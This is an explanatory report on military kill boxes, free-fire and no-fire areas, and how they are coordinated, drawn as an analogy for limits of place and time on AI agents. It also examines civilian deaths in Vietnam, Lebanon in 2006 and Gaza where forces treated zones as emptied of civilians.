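# Limiting Where and When an AI Agent May Act: Lessons from Kill Boxes and Free-Fire Zones

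## What are kill boxes, free-fire areas and no-fire areas?

Kill boxes, free-fire areas and no-fire areas are zones that armed forces mark on a map to settle in advance where their units may use weapons and whom they must ask first. Each zone takes effect at a stated time and often ends at one. A unit may attack inside a kill box or free-fire area without asking the headquarters that set it up, but it may not fire inside a no-fire area, with two narrow exceptions. People who deploy AI agents now use limits of place and time for a similar purpose. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The term covers both weapons that choose their own targets and software that acts on computer systems.

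The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a manual on how land, sea and air forces support one another with fire, defines these terms for American forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a list dated March 2025, still includes a manual of that title, but opening the current texts requires a military access card, so some details may have changed since the public edition.

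### Why forces that share a battlefield need control measures

An artillery shell can climb thousands of feet on its way to a target and cross the path of an aircraft. A pilot who sees armoured vehicles on a road may be looking at the enemy, or at a friendly column that has moved faster than planned. Two friendly units closing on the same town from opposite sides can end up shooting at each other. The cautious approach is to check who else is there before every shot, but each check takes time, and enemy vehicles can move away in the meantime.

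Deconfliction means keeping forces that share a space from harming or obstructing one another. Armed forces do much of this with control measures. A control measure is a line, an area or a block of airspace, with effective times, that sets where forces may fire or move and whom they must ask first. Subordinate commanders must treat it as an order. The map shows which headquarters established each measure and when it takes effect. A sample map from the Joint Chiefs of Staff shows a free-fire area in effect from 0800 to 1600 on a single day, but it also allows a start time alone, so an end time seems to be optional even for a permission to fire.

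Commanders use permissive measures to speed up attacks by removing a need to coordinate before firing. To protect their own forces, they use restrictive measures, which add such a need or prohibit firing. A battlefield has both kinds, and they often overlap. Five of these measures matter most in this report.

| Measure | Kind | Who may establish it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-fire area | Permissive | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Any weapon system may fire into the area without further coordination with the establishing headquarters |
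| Kill box | Permissive, with restrictive parts | The commander of a main part of the force, such as the land component, whom the other parts are supporting | Units may attack targets on the surface without further coordination with that commander, and without a controller clearing each attack |
| Fire support coordination line | Permissive beyond the line | A land or amphibious commander, within that commander's own boundaries | Attacks short of the line need coordination with the commander who drew it; attacks beyond it need coordination with the commanders they affect |
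| No-fire area | Restrictive | A unit of any size | Nobody may fire into the area, or let the effects of fire reach into it, with two exceptions |
| Restrictive fire area | Restrictive | Normally a manoeuvre battalion or a higher headquarters | Fire that exceeds the stated restrictions needs coordination with the establishing headquarters |

A zone's establishing authority is the commander who may open, change and close it. Forbidding fire requires less rank than allowing it. A platoon can set up a no-fire area, but a free-fire area usually requires the commander of a division, which has ten thousand soldiers or more.

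A free-fire area is the simplest of the five. It speeds up attacks and gives aircrews a place to jettison munitions. A kill box is more elaborate, combining a measure for the ground with a matching one for the airspace above. The airspace measure keeps participating aircraft clear of friendly shells. Other restrictions keep out aircraft and ground units that are not taking part, and the forces inside can act freely only because these others are excluded. Partly because friendly troops are supposed to be elsewhere, a kill box does not need terminal attack control, the procedure by which a qualified controller clears each aircraft to release its weapons near friendly troops. Commanders open and close each box by an order to all the forces concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the box is "a measure, not a mission," meaning that it regulates attacks but does not order them.

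A no-fire area prohibits both firing into the area and causing effects there, so a gun crew may not land a shell just outside the edge if the blast will cross it. The headquarters that established the area may approve fire into it, but only one mission at a time. If an enemy inside the area attacks a friendly force that needs immediate protection, that force's commander may also fire back, using the minimum needed to defend it. There is no exception for valuable or fleeting targets. Both exceptions require a person to decide about a single act.

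A restrictive fire area is stricter than a free-fire area but less strict than a no-fire area. Its commander might ban one type of munition, for instance, and allow the rest. Staff can also agree on the size, location and restrictions of such areas in advance, then activate them when the battle moves. Where zones overlap, the stricter one applies. According to *Counterland Operations* (2020), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for air attack on land forces, a no-fire area or other restrictive measure inside a kill box always has priority over the box.

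The fire support coordination line is the hardest of the five to place, because it divides the work between forces with different ranges. Ground commanders think of the area beyond it as the permissive side, but for aircrews it also restricts what they may attack short of it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders put the line well beyond the range of their own artillery to leave room for a fast advance. The U.S. Air Force says this created a sanctuary for Iraqi forces in the strip between the artillery's maximum range and the line. By its account, aircraft attacking that strip still had to go through clearance procedures meant for attacks close to friendly troops, although nobody on the ground could see the targets there.

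That account comes from an airman, whose service gains freedom when the line moves closer to the guns. But the Marines had the same trouble, and drew an extra line, typically 18.6 kilometres ahead of their forward troops, beyond which they could open kill boxes more easily. *Beyond Close Air Support*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, went further and recommended replacing the coordination line with a flexible grid of kill boxes as technology allowed. A control measure in the wrong place causes problems even when it harms nobody on one's own side, and those problems push commanders towards permissive zones.

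### What a permissive zone leaves in force

A crew can fire into a kill box or a free-fire area without first asking the headquarters that established it, but the zone does not by itself authorize an attack on any particular target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that designating either zone, or either of two permissive lines, "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". They add that drawing a fire support coordination line does not turn the ground beyond it into a free-fire area.

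Rules of engagement and the law of war still apply inside the zone. Rules of engagement are a command's orders on when, and against whom, its forces may use force. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks on lawful targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A pilot who finds a lorry in an open kill box must therefore identify it before releasing a weapon, and must leave it alone if it is carrying a family out of a town. The duty to identify a target holds even when crews find and attack it within minutes. The manual's wording is slightly weaker for kill boxes than for the other zones (fire there "should comply" with these rules), but the law of war binds the pilot either way.

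The two kinds of check protect different people. A headquarters knows, or should know, where its own units are, so asking it before firing mostly protects friendly troops and aircraft. Civilians depend far more on the judgement of whoever fires. They also depend on the no-strike list, a register of people and places that forces may not attack, and on the staff officers who turn its entries into no-fire areas and other restrictions on the map. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that if these restrictions are not put in place, civilians near a target may be killed or injured.

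The definitions of a kill box and a free-fire area do not imply that civilians have left. An officer who takes "free-fire area" to mean "empty area" is making a separate assumption. That assumption was part of the practice in the Vietnam War, when these areas were called free-fire zones.

### From map square to permission: the kill box up to 2005

*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the name "kill box" to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany laid a grid over the map to control the airspace quickly. They used its squares to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

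The kill box had its first large test in Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991. Air forces used the boxes to hunt Iraqi ground units beyond the fire support coordination line. Pilots known as killer scouts found targets and kept the aircraft in each box out of one another's way. Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith (2008), in *Kill Box Update*, describe these boxes as serving mainly to control airspace. They give the size as 30 degrees by 30 degrees, which must be a slip for minutes of arc, since 30 minutes of latitude is about the 30 nautical miles they also mention. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses the name for smaller areas. It reports that planners divided the battlefield into 30-mile blocks and then cut each block into kill boxes of 15 miles by 15. Most of Iraq's army was in nine of the larger blocks.

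In the next decade, the term came to cover more than areas open to attack. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the American air command for the region wrote procedures that divided the whole theatre into kill boxes of 30 nautical miles by 30, each made up of nine "keypads" of 10 nautical miles by 10. When a box was "open", aircraft could attack ground forces in it, and the land forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. A box that was not open could be used for any other purpose, including navigation and surveillance. Neuenswander and colleagues give the example of a radio call that sends an aircraft to "kill box 18I for refueling".

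So one term meant both "aircraft may attack here" and "this square on the map". Fillman and DeFore write that the wartime boxes did not imply any prior coordination. Neither article reports an attack caused by the confusion, but a crew that took the name as permission could fire into a square where friendly units were moving freely.

Officers who reviewed the war wanted to separate the two meanings. They recommended, among other things, sending no aircraft to a kill box "unless they are supposed to kill something". Some thought the name too barbaric and tried unsuccessfully to have it changed. In June 2005 the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes manuals for use across the American armed services, published the first shared manual on the subject. The manual classed the kill box, for the first time, as a measure for coordinating fire, and used a separate reference grid to name places.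 The tanker aircraft would now go to "cell 18I". Staff could still use the grid's lines as the edges of a kill box, or draw the edges along a river or as a circle around a point.

The 2005 manual also introduced blue and purple kill boxes. Blue boxes allow attacks only from the air, while purple boxes also allow artillery fire, usually with an altitude limit to keep aircraft and shells apart. Both kinds reflect agreements that the different forces have already reached, so a crew that finds a target can act at once. Fillman and DeFore call this the kill box's entire purpose. A later edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution.

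### AI agents and their fences

An AI agent's fence is the set of limits on where and when it may act and what effects it may have. For a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, the fence might be a stretch of coast, forty minutes and a short list of target types. For an agent that writes software, it might be one folder, one afternoon and a ban on deleting files.

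An officer who opens a kill box for six hours, like an engineer who gives an AI agent access to a folder for an afternoon, makes one decision about a place and a period instead of deciding on each strike or command separately. The similarity is limited, because a pilot in the kill box must still identify each target and apply the law to it, whereas an agent may act within the folder without any person judging each act.

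Whoever makes such a decision relies on facts that will not be checked each time. A zone assumption is a fact that must hold for the permission in a zone to be safe. For a kill box, zone assumptions include that friendly troops are outside it and that every crew has the current boundaries. Many commanders have also assumed that no civilians were inside. For the software agent, the assumption may be that the folder holds only test data, or that the database it can reach is a copy. Any of these can be true when the officer or engineer grants the permission and false an hour later, even though the zone's boundaries have not changed.

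## How is a kill box opened, kept free of conflicts and closed?

A kill box starts as a request from the staff who plan attacks. Other headquarters check the request against their own plans, and every unit concerned must receive the boundaries and times before the box opens. Two public manuals, the joint manual of 2019 and the Department of the Army's *Fire Support* (2011), set out the main steps. *Fire Support* is more specific about some of the mechanics.

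### From request to published order

If intelligence officers expect an enemy column to cross a stretch of open country tomorrow, planners decide whether they need a kill box there during their normal work of choosing targets. According to the Department of the Army, a headquarters' operations cell usually makes the request, and the commander who establishes the kill box gives final approval.

That commander must consult superior, subordinate, supporting and affected commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not explain what each contributes, but the reasons for consulting them are easy to infer. A superior headquarters may know of a special forces team in the area that the planners do not know about. Subordinate units know where their own patrols are going. Supporting commanders supply aircraft and guns, and affected commanders include anyone else whose plans cross the area, such as a neighboring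 division.

The airspace above the box needs its own approval. A headquarters sends its request up the chain of command to the airspace control authority, the commander responsible for all airspace in the operation. That commander settles conflicts between requests and publishes the results in the airspace control order, a regularly updated list of which blocks of airspace are in use and when. A ground commander can therefore have agreement for the area on the ground and still be waiting for the airspace above it.

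Staff then publish the box's type, boundaries, altitudes, start time and duration for other units. The Department of the Army forbids staff to reuse a kill box name. The manual gives no reason, but the rule should stop a crew from mistaking a message about yesterday's box for permission to fire into today's.

Staff send the details by voice, electronic message, database update or map overlay. They use two channels, one for commanders and one for the people who direct fire, to reach units above, below and alongside. When a commander orders a change, the operations cell should also confirm with all the liaison teams that the news has gone out to their forces, because a sender cannot tell from silence whether a unit has received a message.

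Units that receive the same message may still see different things on their screens. In 2011 the Department of the Army warned that some computer systems drew certain boundaries as solid lines while others drew them dashed, and that some showed restrictive measures in red instead of the prescribed black. Some displayed only a measure's type and name, so a box that would open the next day looked the same as one already open, and an officer had to check a properties tab to find out when it was in effect.

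Once the box is open, the U.S. Air Force allows commanders to give aircrew the authority to release weapons. For a kill box short of the fire support coordination line, the air support operations centre, which sits beside the ground division's fire staff, coordinates with the main air headquarters. Attack aircraft contact this centre when they work in that area, so it is also well placed to tell them about changes.

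### Keeping aircraft and shells apart

Staff can separate aircraft from artillery fire by distance, altitude or time. If they use distance, aircraft might attack on one side of a river while the guns fire on the other. This is simple to explain over a radio, but each force can attack only part of the area.

Separation by altitude lets aircraft and artillery attack anywhere in the area at the same time. Aircraft stay above a set height, and gunners choose trajectories that stay below it. This fails if a pilot descends below that height, for example to see a lorry better. Separation by time gives each force the whole area in turn. The guns might stop at 0910 and the aircraft arrive at 0912, so both must keep to the schedule.

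The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe formal and informal airspace arrangements. A formal arrangement is a block or corridor of airspace with a floor, a ceiling, a width and effective times. The one on their sample map runs from 300 to 4,000 feet. When time is short, a battalion can approve an informal arrangement that relies on distance, altitude or time alone. Staff do not normally draw informal arrangements on the map, so a unit that was not part of the discussion may not know they exist.

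A blue kill box, which is for air attack only, typically extends from a maximum altitude down to the ground. Gunners normally may not fire shells through it or let the effects of their fire reach into it. This leaves the box to the aircraft, but it can also keep guns from firing at targets behind it.

A purple kill box typically has a floor for aircraft as well as a ceiling. If these are at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, aircraft can attack from the layer between them while shells pass below and long-range rockets pass above. Commanders can use more weapons this way, but more people have to hear when the box closes. A gun crew that misses the closing of a blue box only stays out longer than it needs to, but if the box is purple, the crew may keep firing into it.

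The colours have not meant the same thing everywhere. According to Neuenswander and colleagues, American forces in Korea in 2008 used each colour for a layer of altitude, so aircrew arriving from another theatre would have had to learn a new code.

Experienced staff have also been wrong about which measures keep out artillery fire. In *Coordination Measures* (2022), Roberts, Shafer and Pope recall believing that a block of reserved airspace protected the aircraft circling in it from artillery as well as from other aircraft. One of them had trained staff for air operations centres, and the other two had been chiefs of combat operations in one. They found that airspace measures did not protect aircraft from artillery, which helps to explain why a kill box combines an airspace measure with one that governs fire.

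A no-fire area takes priority over any kill box around it, so the kill box's permission does not apply inside it. Each no-fire area has its own name (such as "NFA Red 2"), establishing headquarters and effective times.

Staff therefore have to pass on both the box and the no-fire area, and leaving out the no-fire area can be much worse. A crew that isn't told about the box misses a chance to attack, but a crew that is told only about the box might attack a clinic, because nothing on its map shows that a restriction is missing. It seems safest to send the restriction first, or to send both in one message.

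### Changing a zone while forces are using it

Moving a line on the map changes what several forces are allowed to do, and some of them may be in the middle of an attack. For example, each force must ask different people depending on which side of the fire support coordination line it wants to attack.

If an advancing division moves the line forward by ten kilometres, the ground commander takes control of the strip between the old line and the new one. A pilot who has not heard about the move may still attack there without that commander's agreement, just as friendly troops are driving in. If the division moves the line back, aircraft are in danger because gunners who still have the old line may fire into the strip without first coordinating with the aircrews, as they now need to.

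The Joint Chiefs of Staff require notice to all affected forces, early enough for them to take in the change. They leave the length of notice to the commander of the whole force because it depends on the equipment and software available. In 2011 the Department of the Army went slightly further, recommending that this commander set a time standard. Neither manual gives a number of minutes.

Staff can save some of that time by holding measures "on order". They agree on a measure in advance, send its position to every unit and tie it to an event, such as a brigade crossing a river. As the brigade nears the river, staff can estimate when they will need the measure and announce the time. Because every unit already has the position, the final message needs only a name and a time. On the sample map of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one coordination line has a date and time beneath it, and a second has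 only the words "On Order". The Army manual also allows kill boxes to be held on order.

Units should switch to the new line when the commander orders it, not as soon as the brigade crosses. If each unit judged for itself when the brigade had crossed, some would switch too early and others too late. The order lets them all switch at the same time, provided it reaches them.

Cancelling a box follows the same path as any other change. A box can also expire at its published end time, which is much safer than closing it early because an early closing depends entirely on a new message getting through.

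### A patrol that arrives two hours early

In an invented case, a commander opens a purple kill box called Heron from 0800 to 1600. A no-fire area covers everything within 500 metres of a clinic inside the box. A friendly patrol plans to enter Heron on foot when it closes at 1600, but the patrol is ahead of schedule and will reach the edge at 1400.

| Time | What happens | Who must know, and by when |
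|---|---|---|
| 1800 the day before | Staff plan the box, and the patrol plans its route | The planners and the patrol's battalion must know each other's times before the commander approves the box |
| 0600 | Staff publish the box and the no-fire area | Every aircrew, gun crew and rocket unit that may fire into Heron needs both before 0800 |
| 0800 | Heron opens | A unit that has not confirmed the no-fire area should hold its fire |
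| 1230 | The patrol leader realizes that the patrol will arrive at 1400 | The battalion must know at once, and then the headquarters that set up Heron |
| 1245 | The commander decides to close Heron at 1330 | Aircraft in the box or on their way to it, and all the gun and rocket units, must know before 1330 |
| 1330 | Heron closes, and the operations cell has confirmation from every force | The patrol leader must know before the patrol crosses the edge at 1400 |
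| 1600 | The original end time passes | Anyone who missed the early closing now stops as well, if they have the right end time |

Friendly troops are about to enter a kill box that was opened on the assumption that they would stay outside it. The patrol leader is the first to know but cannot close the box. The commander who can close it has no reason to do so until the report arrives, so the troops' safety depends on it arriving in time.

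In this example, the staff need fifteen minutes to decide and forty-five to pass on the decision and confirm that it was received. If the patrol leader reports at 1230, the box closes at 1330, half an hour before the patrol arrives. If the report comes at 1330, the box stays open until 1430, and by then the patrol has been inside it for thirty minutes.

If the report arrives late, it is better to stop the patrol outside the box until 1600, because the battalion then has to reach one patrol leader instead of every crew that might fire. The patrol may be unable to stop if it is under attack or carrying a wounded soldier. Its commander could also set up a no-fire area around the troops, since a unit of any size may do so. But the area would protect them only once the crews had heard of it, so setting it up takes almost as many messages as closing the box.

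A late message is more dangerous when it closes the box early than when it extends it. If a crew misses an extension until 1800, it stops at 1600 and nobody gets hurt. If it misses the early closing, it may fire at 1410 under a valid order, without breaking any rule it knew about. The crew should still identify its target before firing, but a friendly patrol may be hard to tell from an enemy one at a distance, and crews have confused the two in real wars.

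The clinic's no-fire area should stay in effect after kill box Heron closes. Closing the box ends the permission to fire there without coordination, but a unit that coordinates may still attack a target in the area.

### Instructions that the computers could not carry out

The procedure assumes that staff can enter a kill box into the systems other forces use. In 2020, American doctrine centres discovered that for about fifteen years staff had been unable to do this in the way the manual described.

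A program called the Theater Battle Management Core System produces the airspace control order in a standard military message format, which has a fixed code for each kind of measure. Computers at other headquarters read the codes and draw the measures on their own maps. If a measure has no code, staff have to enter it as a different kind of measure or send it another way.

When the first shared kill box manual came out in 2005, its writers assumed that the software would be updated to match. Fillman and DeFore explain why it was not. The agency that maintains the format created a code for the 2006 version, KILLBX (six characters was the safe limit), but could not make anyone adopt that version. In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the program, and from then on paid only to keep the old one running. The replacement had still not arrived in 2022, so the order stayed in the 2004 version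 of the format, which reflected the doctrine of 2003.

The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual therefore contained instructions that staff could not carry out on their systems. Fillman and DeFore call these instructions "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect". Units in the field made up their own workarounds. A standing instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff required the services to use the current version of the format, but Fillman and DeFore say the services had ignored this requirement for more than seventeen years because it was a low budget priority.

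Officers in those years had worried about a different program. In 2008 the group revising the manual turned down a rival scheme, partly because it needed a tool that was not due until 2009. Neuenswander and colleagues report that the group did not want to depend on something "untried and untested". That was reasonable, but it would have been just as useful to test the program staff were already using. Fillman and DeFore say that later editions of that program were released without such a test.

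Roberts and colleagues also found that the message format and the joint manual on airspace put certain other measures in a different category from the one used in joint doctrine on fire support. In 2010 a working group cut 168 kinds of use to 97, and specialists agreed that airspace measures should in future also keep out artillery fire unless the gunners had coordinated it. According to Fillman and DeFore, the program could not add any tactic developed after 2003 to the order, so presumably it could not incorporate these changes either.

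The old 2004 format had the advantage that every force had to be able to read it, so their computers could keep exchanging orders while other software changed quickly. Upgrading only some forces could have been worse, because a kill box might then have appeared on some screens and not on others.

The Army and Air Force doctrine centres wanted the manual to specify which type of restricted airspace to use for the upper half of a kill box, because the choice affected how the computers that direct fire would respond. While looking into this, reviewers found that the program had no KILLBX code.

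The Air Land Sea Application Center then ran a test across the services. It worked out a way of building a kill box from the codes that the 2004 format did have, and in December 2021 tried it live on these systems:

| Force | Systems in the test |
|---|---|
| Air Force | The Theater Battle Management Core System, with five tools for requesting airspace, planning missions and following them, and a prototype airspace management program |
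| Army | Its airspace system, its artillery computer system and its air and missile defence workstation |
| Marine Corps | The Theater Battle Management Core System, the artillery computer system and an aviation command system |
| Navy | The same three systems as the Marine Corps, a mission-planning system and the E-2C Hawkeye, a radar aircraft |
| All forces | Systems for coordinating deep attacks, for global command and for displaying maps |

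The method worked in the sense that the order carried the kill box from one system to another and the artillery computers responded correctly to its parts. Fillman and DeFore describe the exact construction, which is not public, as the best available set of compromises.

After the test, the working group recommended that every kill box appear on the airspace control order or an update to it. An entry shows that the forces have finished coordinating and that the box is an official order. Without one, Fillman and DeFore write, it would be very difficult to ensure everyone knew about the box.

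In past wars, staff issued up to twelve updates a day in the opening phase, or one every two hours on average. The patrol in the example gave ninety minutes' warning, so even at that pace the next routine update might have come too late. The manual has other options for targets that appear too suddenly for an update, but the surest way to close a kill box early would probably be to radio the crews and correct the order afterwards.

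The test also confirmed that staff still had to track the status of each kill box by hand, for both fire and airspace, at every level from the main air headquarters down. The order could show that Heron existed and when it was due to close, but staff needed manually updated records to know whether it was open at 1345. Fillman and DeFore give no figures for how quickly staff updated those records after a change, or how often the records were wrong.

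## What happened when civilians had not left the zone?

The order that closes a kill box goes to commanders, aircrews and gun crews, who can confirm that they have received it. People who live inside a zone learn about it from a leaflet, a loudspeaker, a phone message or a painted block by the road, and the staff who sent the warning often cannot tell who has understood it or is able to leave. In the American war in Vietnam, Israel's war in southern Lebanon in 2006 and its war in Gaza since 2023, soldiers, commanders or ministers still treated certain areas as though the civilians had gone.

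### Vietnam: free-fire zones and specified strike zones

American forces began using free-fire zones in South Vietnam in 1965. The historian Gareth Porter, writing for the news agency IPS, describes them as areas where aircraft and artillery could fire freely once the South Vietnamese province chief had approved. He adds that province chiefs routinely gave this approval.

Free-fire zones were based on the assumption that civilians would leave when told to, so that only the enemy would remain. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, wrote in his memoirs that once the zones existed, "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant", and that troops could operate there without fear of civilian casualties.

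His own headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), had reasoned differently during the war, in a way that implied that where people lived was poor evidence of which side they were on. In Directive 525-3 of October 1966, on keeping down civilian casualties, MACV wrote that forces largely beyond a rice farmer's control decided whether the government or the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, held the farmer's hamlet. The Department of the Army (1970) later printed this directive among the exhibits of its inquiry into the My Lai massacre. In an April 1967 directive on property and food, MACV added that people who had lived under the Viet Cong were "not necessarily hostile" and might not have chosen to live under them.

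In the one sentence on zones in Directive 525-3, MACV told commanders that "specified strike zones" (the new official name for free-fire zones) should exclude populated areas "except those in accepted VC bases". MACV therefore expected some zones to contain inhabited villages.

Lewis Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, writes in *Free Fire Zones* that the military dropped the term "free-fire zone" in the late 1960s, largely because the practice included acts that the United States would now regard as illegal. MACV was already using the new name in 1966, but officers questioned years later still called the areas free-fire zones, so the change seems to have had little effect on how troops thought of them.

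Inside a zone, gunners could use unobserved fire, shelling a map position while nobody watched where the shells landed. MACV Directive 525-18 (January 1968) set out when artillery could do this.

| Where the target is | Unobserved fire | Observed fire |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a specified strike zone | Allowed against all targets, because South Vietnamese authorities have already approved the zone | No separate rule |
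| In an uninhabited area outside the zones | Needs approval from a province or district official or commander, unless the target is an enemy force in contact | Needs no approval if the target is clearly hostile, and otherwise needs the same approval |
| In a village or hamlet where noncombatants live | Not allowed | Needs an observer and the approval of the province or district chief |

Gunners also had to warn a village before firing on it, even if the enemy was shooting from it, unless troops were moving through and a warning would have endangered their mission. Inside a zone, one approval covered all the fire that followed. MACV did not explain which row applied to an inhabited hamlet within a zone, although its exception for Viet Cong bases made such hamlets likely. An artillery officer who relied on the first row could shell the hamlet without seeing it, whereas the third row required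 an observer and an official's consent.

MACV wanted troops to warn people of air strikes and operations by leaflet and broadcast "whenever possible", with due regard to the security and success of the mission, so a commander who needed surprise could omit the warning. Staff could also use loudspeakers and send teams to speak to villagers in person. They were to tell people to avoid the Viet Cong and protect themselves from battle damage.

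Many people did not leave. Simons reports that some could not read the leaflets and that hurried, forcible evacuations left large numbers of defenceless civilians behind. Others refused to go. According to the Toledo Blade, an American newspaper that reviewed thousands of military records in 2003, the Army ordered villagers out of the Song Ve Valley in 1967 and declared the whole basin a free-fire zone because they would not leave. The Army therefore knew that people were still in the valley when it made the declaration.

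Tiger Force, a platoon of the 101st Airborne Division, operated in the valley. The Blade found that its members entered villages and openly fired on civilians at least twelve times. In one village near Chu Lai they killed six people, including two children. None of the six was armed or in uniform. Of the 30 war-crime cases the Army investigated in the unit, 19 were in free-fire zones.

At least eight officers with authority over Tiger Force, mostly captains and majors, swore to Army investigators that a free-fire zone gave the men the right to "kill anything that moved", so the killers were not simply ignoring their officers. A former private, Douglas Teeters, told the Blade that if the dead were civilians, they "shouldn't have been out there". In Porter's retelling, members of the platoon recalled that General Westmoreland visited them in 1967 and said that people outside the camps were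 communist sympathisers who were not supposed to be there. The soldiers were remembering a conversation from decades earlier, but their account matches what Westmoreland published under his own name.

According to the Blade, the actual rule for the zones was much narrower, and troops could open fire without approval only if someone had attacked them and the target was military. That rule is hard to reconcile with the artillery directive, which let gunners hit any target area in a zone without seeing it. Infantry who worked beside those gunners may have found it hard to believe that they had to follow a stricter rule.

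The Army's investigation of Tiger Force began in 1971 and ended in 1975 without charges against anyone.

#### Did the directive protect people in Viet Cong areas?

On 16 March 1968, American troops killed as many as 400 civilians at My Lai. Lieutenant General William Peers led the Army's inquiry into why the first investigations had failed to expose the killing. In his report, Peers blamed Frank Barker, the task force commander, for orders that failed to distinguish combatants from noncombatants and "conveyed an understanding that only the enemy remained". He recommended disciplinary action against 30 officers, including two generals, but according to Porter did not hold the higher command responsible. In support, he cited Directive 525-3, listing among its main points that strike zones should exclude populated areas but omitting its exception for Viet Cong bases.

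Porter argues that the missing words reverse the meaning. In the directive, MACV warned against embittering people in areas "temporarily controlled" by the Viet Cong. Porter takes this to mean that MACV's policy of humane treatment covered only contested areas and left people under long-standing communist rule open to indiscriminate attack.

Porter is right that Peers misdescribed the rule. The exception Peers left out matters because it covers the places where American troops were most likely to meet villagers they distrusted. But Porter claims more than the directive supports. MACV never told troops to regard villagers in the bases as combatants. It attached no such exception to its guidance on warnings, the choice of air strikes or care for the injured, and it wanted a plan for civil aid in each operation, even where the Viet Cong had been in control. The exception allowed a commander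 to put a zone over an inhabited village, and the artillery rule then let gunners fire into it blind, so villagers could die without anyone having judged their loyalty.

Porter also suggests that Peers was motivated by his hope of commanding the Eighth Army, for which he needed the goodwill of Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff. The evidence is one interview with the inquiry's special counsel, James Walsh. Readers can compare the two versions of the rule without knowing Peers's motive.

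### Southern Lebanon, 2006

Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, from 12 July to 14 August 2006. Israeli forces used leaflets, radio, recorded phone calls and loudspeakers to tell people in southern Lebanon to leave, at first in particular villages and later across the area south of the Litani River. A leaflet of early August warned that Israel would bomb any vehicle moving in that area, on suspicion that it carried rockets, equipment or fighters. Families who had not yet left were still under instructions to leave, but now risked being bombed if they drove.

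Thousands of people stayed. Some were old, ill or wounded, some could not afford a taxi at wartime prices, and others kept essential services running. Israeli aircraft had also destroyed roads and bridges, and some families heard about attacks on fleeing cars and thought they were safer at home.

On 27 July Israel's justice minister, Haim Ramon, said on army radio that everyone still in southern Lebanon was a terrorist connected in some way to Hezbollah. His remark shows only that a member of the government was willing to say this publicly during the war, not that pilots were ordered to act on it.

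*Why They Died*, a 2007 report by the international campaign group Human Rights Watch, examined 94 Israeli attacks that killed 510 civilians and 51 combatants, about half of the 1,109 or more Lebanese deaths in the war. Researchers interviewed witnesses, inspected the sites and visited graveyards, where graves often show who was a fighter because Hezbollah openly honours its dead. In most cases they found no sign of fighters or weapons at the place and time of the attack. Human Rights Watch concluded that Israel had acted as if all civilians had obeyed its warnings, although it knew that many had not.

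The proportion of civilians in these cases, about nine in ten, can't be generalized to the whole war, because the researchers looked for attacks that had killed civilians. Witnesses may also have missed fighters who were there, or kept quiet about them. The graveyard checks partly address this second problem, but they would not reveal a rocket launcher that Hezbollah had moved before the researchers arrived.

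Israel replied that Hezbollah was responsible for the deaths because it hid fighters and rockets among civilians, and that the warnings were meant to save lives. Human Rights Watch agreed that Hezbollah had sometimes stored weapons in villages and fired from populated areas, and called those acts violations too. It disagreed with Israel about how often this explained the civilian deaths. Its researchers said Hezbollah launched most of its rockets from prepared positions outside the villages.

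The Israeli military's inquiry into its bombing of a house in Qana gives the clearest account of how a warning affected a targeting decision. Two extended families were sheltering in the house when Israeli aircraft bombed it on 30 July, killing at least 27 people, more than half of them children. The inquiry found that the attack had followed the military's guidelines for firing on suspicious structures in villages whose residents it had warned to leave, near places from which Hezbollah was launching rockets. It also stated that officers had believed there were no civilians in the house and would not have attacked otherwise.

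So the military had made the warning one of the conditions for attacking a building on suspicion, though it did not claim a right to kill people who had ignored the warning. It assumed the villagers had left, so an occupied house looked more like a Hezbollah position than it would have in a village full of families.

### Gaza from 2023: numbered blocks and reported lethal zones

On 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military told the roughly 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south. About a week later, the military dropped leaflets warning that anyone who stayed in the north might be identified as an accomplice of a terrorist organisation. When journalists asked what this meant, the military said it had no intention of treating people who had not left as members of Hamas. This contradicted the leaflet, which was all that residents had been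 given.

On 1 December 2023 the Israeli military published a map that divided Gaza into more than 600 numbered blocks. The map let it order people out of a few streets at a time, so that in principle their neighbours would not have to leave unnecessarily. But residents had to know their block's number, and many had no electricity or internet connection to open the map. The BBC later found errors in some warnings, including lists of blocks that did not match the areas shaded on the accompanying maps. The military rejected the suggestion that its warnings were confusing.

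Repeated orders also wore people down. By July 2026, Assem Dawla of Gaza City was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time since the war began, he told Reuters (*Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone*, South China Morning Post, 2026). A family that has already fled several times has less money, fewer belongings and little reason to expect the next place to be safe.

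Soldiers have described areas where their units shot anyone who entered. The best-known accounts concern the Netzarim corridor, a strip across the middle of Gaza that the Israeli military held to separate north from south. In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published Yaniv Kubovich's interviews with soldiers and officers who had served there. They described a line north of the corridor that was not on any map given to Palestinians, and said their units shot anyone who crossed it. One described the killing of an unarmed boy of about sixteen. When a soldier objected that the dead person looked like a civilian, a commander replied that everyone who crossed the line was a terrorist.

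An officer told Haaretz that his unit had reported killing about 200 militants, but intelligence staff could confirm only ten of them as known Hamas members. The unit had therefore counted people as militants without knowing who they were, although some of the other 190 may have been fighters whose names intelligence staff did not know. The Israeli military replied that its forces in the corridor followed orders and procedures that its most senior commanders had approved.

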